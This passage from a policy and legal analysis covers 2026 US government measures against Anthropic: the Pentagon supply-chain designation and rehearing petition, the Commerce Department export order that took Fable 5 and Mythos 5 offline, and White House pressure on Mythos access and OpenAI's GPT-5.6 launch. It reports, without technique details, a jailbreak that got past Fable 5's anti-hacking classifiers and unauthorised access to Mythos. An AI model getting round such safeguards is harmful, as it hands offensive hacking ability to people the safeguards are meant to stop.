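On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The side that loses there could still go to the Supreme Court.

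### A military's needs and a supplier's rights

The Pentagon's best argument is that soldiers should not have to depend on a supplier's permission. A contract cannot define "autonomous warfare" precisely enough to settle every case in advance, so a commander in the middle of an operation might have to ask Anthropic whether a use is allowed, or hesitate because the answer is unclear. Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, a president who misuses AI can be voted out. The D.C. Circuit's majority made a similar point when it wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

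Anthropic accepts much of this. It says in its brief that it has never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose contractors and negotiate terms. It objects to what happened after the negotiations failed. A company that cannot decline a term without being called a national security threat has little freedom to negotiate, and the threat also puts pressure on every other supplier that sees it. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

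Avoiding a supplier's veto is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason for the designation. The government's strongest reply is that other contractors had built Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from those products. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Judge Lin pointed out that Michael's memo never gave this reason and that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors.

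The clean-break argument is reasonable for military systems, but it cannot justify banning Claude from the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, or ordering contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost

Agencies acted on the president's post within hours. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. An internal State Department message gave instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Homeland Security also cut off or prohibited use of Claude.

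More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so by the company's own estimate, the measures put at risk at least ten times as much revenue as the contract.

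The actual losses are uncertain. The estimate assumed that the measures would take full effect, but the injunction blocked most of them after a month. In September, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue was growing in the spring. Judge Lin gave those reports little weight because the growth came after her injunction, but the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive the dispute as long as the courts limited the measures.

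Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic's government contracts were cancelled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. In the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

Much of the civilian government could use Claude again by the spring. The GSA restored Anthropic's products to its systems and purchasing lists on 3 April. Later that month, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the company's new Mythos model. Some agencies may never have stopped using Claude, as Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration or the Federal Reserve Board had carried out the ban.

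The D.C. Circuit's ruling left Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them, but not from the rest of the federal market. The company has kept both restrictions. It had agreed to drop most of its other limits on military use before the ultimatum, and it made no further concessions after the Pentagon's threats in February.

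## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it had no power over Anthropic's other customers. The Commerce Department has some power over them through export law. One day in June 2026, while Anthropic was still waiting for final rulings on its supply-chain designations, officials asked it to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company left them online. That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use them. By night, the company had switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. The order lasted 18 days.

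### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests related to hacking. An older model answered those requests instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

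According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

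An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". By the source's account, the models were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

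Anthropic complied but publicly objected to the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. But it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

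### What the two sides dispute

Most of the people who described Friday's calls did so anonymously. The fullest named account from the government's side came from David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post he published the day after the calls. His account is second-hand, reporting what he had come to believe from conversations inside and outside government. Other officials and people close to Anthropic gave their accounts to reporters, notably in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and a Reuters story published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

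| Question | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Officials had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the new executive order on AI | The government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release | Fox Business; Miami Herald |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company received no details and never refused to fix anything | Tom's Hardware; Fox Business |
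| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Fox Business |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find | Fox Business; Anthropic |
| Did the White House fear that a China-linked group had used Mythos? | Yes, according to one person familiar with the matter | Officials never raised it in talks about the jailbreak | Tom's Hardware |

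The two accounts of the refusal may describe the same conversation. Without technical details, Anthropic could not have repaired the flaw in 90 minutes, so it could have satisfied officials in time only by taking the models down, which it did not do. Its executives argued instead that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. An official who believed there was an emergency could easily have heard that as a refusal. Both sides' accounts imply that the company turned down the request to withdraw the models, but the two sides still disagree about whether it also turned down a request to fix them.

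Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every model it tested could also write such code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

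The government's better argument is that the next jailbreak might have exposed more of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic itself had said that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find one that unlocked a wide range of these abilities. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls based on what a model adds to an adversary's existing tools from controls based on what the model can do at all. Anthropic argued on the first basis and the official largely on the second. A government that waits for proof of harm may act too late, because it cannot take back a capability that has spread. But the underlying model was just as capable on 9 June,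 when officials let the launch go ahead.

Officials also gave different reasons for keeping the model offline. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which quotes Axios, another official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. On that reasoning, even a complete fix would not have ended the restriction, and the order was a way to delay the model.

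Some observers suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, as Rozenshtein noted three days later. Amazon's warning is enough to explain why officials became alarmed that evening, but the bad relationship may help explain why they went from a phone call to a binding order in a single afternoon.

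### How the letter worked

The letter was an "is-informed letter", a tool that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comments that a new rule normally requires. The bureau had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one combined several pieces of export law:

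1. It treated the two models as controlled technology under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
2. It cited a danger under 15 C.F.R. 744.22. That regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
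3. It required a licence to export the models to "any destination worldwide", or to give them to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).
4. It extended the requirement to deemed exports, which covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the letter placed no restriction on them.
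5. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

The order was formally a licence requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for licences. But the bureau normally licenses identifiable transactions, and Anthropic ran a mass-market service with no list of which customers were foreign.

The second step is hard to reconcile with the third, because a regulation about the military intelligence services of a few countries became the basis for a rule that covered a hospital in Denmark. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a rule covering every foreigner. Officials could answer that spies can hide their nationality and route their connections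 through Denmark. That concern is reasonable for any online service, but if it were enough to justify a worldwide rule, the regulation's list of countries would have little purpose.

The order may also have been broad for a practical reason. Anthropic already blocked access from China, so a narrower order would probably have left Fable 5 online. If officials wanted the model taken offline, they needed a restriction too broad for the company to apply user by user.

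On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily before issuing the order. If the notice requirement applies to interim controls, the department could not lawfully have gone from a warning to an order in one day.

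### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

The order assumed that when an engineer in Toronto, for example, gets an answer from Fable 5 running on a server in Virginia, the exchange exports something or releases it to a foreign person. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether that something could be the model's weights, the answer, or access to the running model.

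The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, because anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. But the engineer in Toronto never receives them. A control on weights would apply to foreign employees at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that this could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A model's answers do cross the border, and some could count as technology. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled cyberweapon might qualify. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers were meant to block. It could support a ban on all use only if the classifiers had failed badly. The letter did not rely on this theory. It named the two models themselves as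 the controlled items and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any other controlled item that they could help someone make or use.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions in which the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed remote use of computers. In 2009 the bureau said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that a customer creates with that power and then exports. In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no deemed export licence for foreign IT staff who can see a customer's controlled data. In 2014 it said that "there is no export of software" when customers use software online without downloading it.

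The 2014 opinion fits Fable 5 closely, since the engineer uses the model without downloading it. The 2009 opinion is less helpful to Anthropic than it looks, because it assumes that the customer creates the technology and the provider only supplies the machine, whereas Anthropic's model writes the answer. If an answer contained controlled information, Anthropic would have trouble arguing that only the customer had exported it. The opinions are also based on particular facts and don't bind the bureau as a statute would. But they were still on its website in June 2026, and a whole industry had relied on them for more than a decade.

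For foreigners inside the United States, the government needed to show a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably could not. In 2016 the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and Fable users do not see the model's weights or code.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, turn object code back into something like the source. A Fable user gets less than the object code, since Anthropic doesn't hand over the program in any form.

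The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Together, those answers may transfer something close to the technology itself. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way, so it could hardly deny the danger in court. The Harvard essay responds that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not turn object code into a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not do so for access to a model. The order also applied from a user's first question, although distillation requires a great many. The risk of distillation would better support a limit on bulk use, or a licence requirement for companies that build rival models.

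Treating access as a release would also create a problem for the government, because export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had arguably released it to the public on 9 June, three days before the letter. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public.

Earlier rules on AI did not go this far. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule placed the most capable closed models under export control (JD Supra, 2025), but Mayer Brown notes that it controlled their weights, not the models themselves. The department had stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, and even if enforced, it would not have covered the engineer in Toronto.

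Sanctions law may not offer a better basis, even though the Treasury already uses it to bar Americans from supplying certain cloud services to Russia. The statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter weakened the government's case because it imposed controls on the models as a whole. A court would probably have accepted limits on foreign employees' access to the weights, and perhaps on particular kinds of answers, but the ban on all foreign use was much harder to defend.

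### The bill that would settle the question

Congress was already considering whether to extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and supporters were still urging senators to act on the new bill in late June.

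The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location. Officials could require a licence for remote access, as they do for exports, if the commerce secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If Fable 5 counted as a controlled item, the definition would cover both the engineer in Toronto and a French student in Boston using the same server in Virginia.

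Opponents of the June order argued that nobody would need the Remote Access Security Act if existing law already covered remote access. The bill's sponsors had said much the same. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) quotes Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, as saying that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover it.

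These statements are good evidence of what the House believed in January 2026, but weaker evidence of what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Courts are often wary of letting a later Congress interpret an earlier one's work. The members were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) discusses the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on that problem. The rule concerns the use of computing power and does not decide whether a model's reply to a prompt is an export.

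Even if the act had been in force in June, it would have resolved only part of the objection to the order. The department would have had power over remote access, but it would still have had to write regulations specifying which items needed a licence and keep two congressional committees informed as it did so. It would also have looked just as odd to impose a worldwide restriction because of the risk from a few countries' intelligence services.

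### Legion Legaltech v. United States

The only lawsuit to test the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal software. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to throw out the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It told the court that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It also argued that the department had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

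Legion could show that the government had caused its loss of access more easily than a customer affected by an informal request could. It could point to a signed letter and Anthropic's public statement that the letter was the reason for the shutdown. It also had employees in Canada, whom the letter directly covered. The government could still have argued that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, had cut off Legion's American staff.

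Legion's claim of harm was less convincing. It said each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*), but the model had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models were still available.

Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the dispute. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An export order that lasts less than three weeks can do serious damage and end before a court decides whether it is legal, so the department can make the same legal claim again without having had to defend it.

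### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, explains that people can open an account with little more than an email address and without stating their citizenship, and that they can disguise their location with cheap software. Even a perfect location check would not have identified a foreign engineer working in a San Francisco office.

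Anthropic could presumably have complied by other means, though R Street calls that impossible. Banks verify customers' identities, and Anthropic could presumably have built a system that asked for passports or residence permits and reopened the models to Americans who supplied them. But that would have taken time, and the order took effect immediately. A grace period of a few weeks might have let Americans keep their access. Officials did not offer one, and they had first asked Anthropic to take the models down for everybody.

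Transformer therefore argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it off entirely. The sequence of events supports this view. The government had no obvious legal tool for delaying a release, but export law could achieve the same result. On this reading, the June order put Americans first only in its wording, since Americans would lose access too.

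On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a second letter dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes it. The letter called the recipients "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, and it let Lutnick alter the list at any time.

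| User | Did the 12 June letter require a licence? | Access from 12 June | Access after the 26 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| American subscriber to Fable 5 | No | None | None |
| American employee of a listed organisation | No | None | Mythos 5 |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | Yes | None | Mythos 5 |
| Glasswing partner abroad | Yes | None | None |

After the second letter, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A French engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos 5. An American who had paid for Fable 5 could use neither model, even though export law had never stopped Anthropic from serving that customer.

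There was a security case for putting American organisations first. Mythos 5 can find flaws in the software that runs power grids and banks, and their defenders needed to repair those flaws before attackers found them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through Glasswing in early June. The shutdown had therefore taken a defensive tool away from American companies as well as allied ones. But defenders abroad also protect software that Americans use. The officials who chose the list left allies to wait, and some allies described the shutdown as a "kill switch".

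*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after the order, many more American businesses were discussing open models, which they can download and run themselves. The most capable open models are Chinese, so a measure meant to protect American technology may have pushed some American customers towards Chinese alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, writes that strict American controls on satellites, encryption and other technologies similarly encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. However, Kahn reports only that businesses were discussing open models, and an 18-day interruption may have been too short to make many of them switch.

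### What Anthropic gave to end the order

Officials and Anthropic negotiated daily for more than two weeks. Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

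Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. The company added that government testers at CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had treated as a reason for a worldwide ban.

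The withdrawal also came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. The department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

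Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its staff would work alongside government testers. It would also share its threat reports with officials before publishing them and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, so the order did not produce all of it. But it was now making these promises to a department that had shown it could shut down a product within hours. Although no statute requires Anthropic to keep them, the threat of another letter gives it a strong reason to, even if a court might find that letter unlawful.

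After the withdrawal, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to anyone abroad. But on the day the controls ended, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have the model. US organisations already had it. The government was still helping to decide who got it next, with the company's consent and without an order in force.

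## Two informal requests: limiting Mythos and staggering GPT-5.6

Since April, before the Commerce Department issued any order, officials had been trying to influence who could use Anthropic's Mythos models. That month the White House objected to the company's plan to share an early version with more organisations. In late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. Neither request had legal force. Anthropic waited about five weeks, then announced an expansion more than twice the size of the one officials had opposed. OpenAI let the government approve its first customers one by one, and released the model to the public 13 days after those customers got access.

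### The April objection to more Mythos users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, in early April. The company considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and instead offered the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Most were American, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Until shortly before June, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only known foreign user, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*.

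Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. On 29 April an administration official confirmed that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan, as Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency was already using the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

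A recent incident gave the security worry some support. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. Every new partner adds accounts that someone could steal or share. But the programme had about 50 partners when this happened, so keeping it small did not guarantee that intruders would stay out.

Delaying defenders' access to Mythos also carried a security risk. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but organisations outside the programme could not use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that timeline, a delay would protect the public only if defenders used the time to fix their software.

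The argument about computing power is harder to judge because neither side published figures. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

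Later events slightly favour Anthropic's account. It quadrupled its number of partners the following month, which a company short of computing capacity would have had little reason to do. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to get and use Mythos. For those agencies, the lack of guidance was a more immediate obstacle than computing capacity. This may not have applied to the National Security Agency, which was already using the model.

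If officials had feared only a shortage, they could have secured capacity for agencies through a contract or a rated order under the Defense Production Act, and let Anthropic decide how many partners to have. They opposed the expansion itself, which suggests that they were more concerned about security than about a shortage, or that they did not trust Anthropic to keep enough capacity free.

### From 70 organisations to 150

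Anthropic had good reason to negotiate because it was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and the White House was drafting an executive action that could let civilian agencies work around the designation. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Amodei in April to improve relations. Defying the White House over 70 partners could have ended Anthropic's best chance of getting its models back into government. Anthropic said it was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in".

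Foreign governments and banks soon joined the lobbying. The plan that the White House opposed had included organisations in Japan, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which summarises a Nikkei report. On 12 May Bessent met Japan's three largest banks in Japan. The American side signalled it would "positively consider" giving them Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Nikkei reported that Bessent had probably told the banks they were getting it, according to Bridge's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026).

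The two accounts differ on how firm the offer was, but in both, the banks looked to the US Treasury secretary for access to a private company's product. Japan's government had also asked both Washington and Anthropic to give the banks access.

On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries once each met its security requirements. The new countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a person who spoke to the Financial Times. The additions also included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Anthropic did not publish the names, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the original 70 were among the 150.

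### Had officials agreed?

Anthropic's announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), says the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It does not say that the White House approved the expansion, though Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to mention approval if it had received it. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* relies on the company's word for the claim of collaboration. Neither Reuters nor the Financial Times quotes an American official who endorsed the expansion.

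Bessent's meeting is better evidence because it shows a cabinet member supporting part of the expansion three weeks before the announcement. *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (The Nation, 2026) reported on 22 May that the Japanese government and companies would have the model within two weeks, and attributed this to American plans. But support for giving Japanese banks access does not establish support for giving it to all 150 organisations.

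Later events suggest that any agreement was partial or fragile. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* links a dispute over SK Telecom's access to the 12 June export order. It quotes a person close to the administration who said a series of events had convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its most advanced technology. Officials might have approved SK Telecom and then learned something new about it, or they might never have approved it.

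Most likely, the White House dropped its general opposition during May and some senior officials helped particular allies. Whether anyone in government approved the final list remains unknown.

Foreign partners gained less than promised. Ten days after the announcement, the export order interrupted the expansion, and on 1 July a European Commission spokesperson still hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

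### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

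On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited launch and spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

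The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or keep the number so low.

OpenAI complied with the request but criticised the process on the same day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and "global partners". It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. Agencies had not yet built the testing framework that the president had ordered on 2 June.

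The restriction also covered more than OpenAI's most powerful model. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI said Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. If so, holding Terra back would have done little for security. But OpenAI also reported that all three versions improved strongly on a test of hacking ability when they had more time to reason, so officials had some reason to check the cheaper models too.

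During the preview, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" (*Scoop*). OpenAI announced late that night that all three models would launch on Thursday 9 July.

### Was that permission?

A White House official disputed the report of government approval. The official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order. The people involved had described the government's role in several ways.

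| Who described it | The government's part | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, to staff, 25 June | "Approving access customer by customer" | The Information |
| OpenAI, to the public, 26 June | Asked for a limited preview; received information about who was taking part | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, explaining the process, 26 June | Gave feedback on names that OpenAI shared | Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* |
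| A source familiar with the talks, 7 July | Gave a "green light" to the broad launch | Axios |
| A White House official, in reply | Neither required nor granted permission | Axios |

The official was right about the law, since the order's framework is voluntary, but the statement is hard to accept as an account of what happened. OpenAI said publicly that a limited preview was not how it wanted to release models. If the decision had been entirely the company's, it could have launched GPT-5.6 for everyone on 26 June.

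Altman's memo is the strongest evidence that officials were approving customers, because he wrote it before anyone was arguing publicly about whether to call it approval. The memo is not conclusive, because a chief executive explaining a delay to staff has some reason to stress the government's role. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the government approved each partner's name.

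The broad launch may have depended on officials not objecting, rather than on their formal approval. OpenAI said that officials knew it planned to launch widely very soon and supported the plan, barring any concerns from further testing. The company could then truthfully say that it was going ahead with its own plan, and the White House that it had not granted permission.

The choice of words has consequences for customers who were left out. If the government made no decision, they have no decision to appeal.

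### Why OpenAI went along

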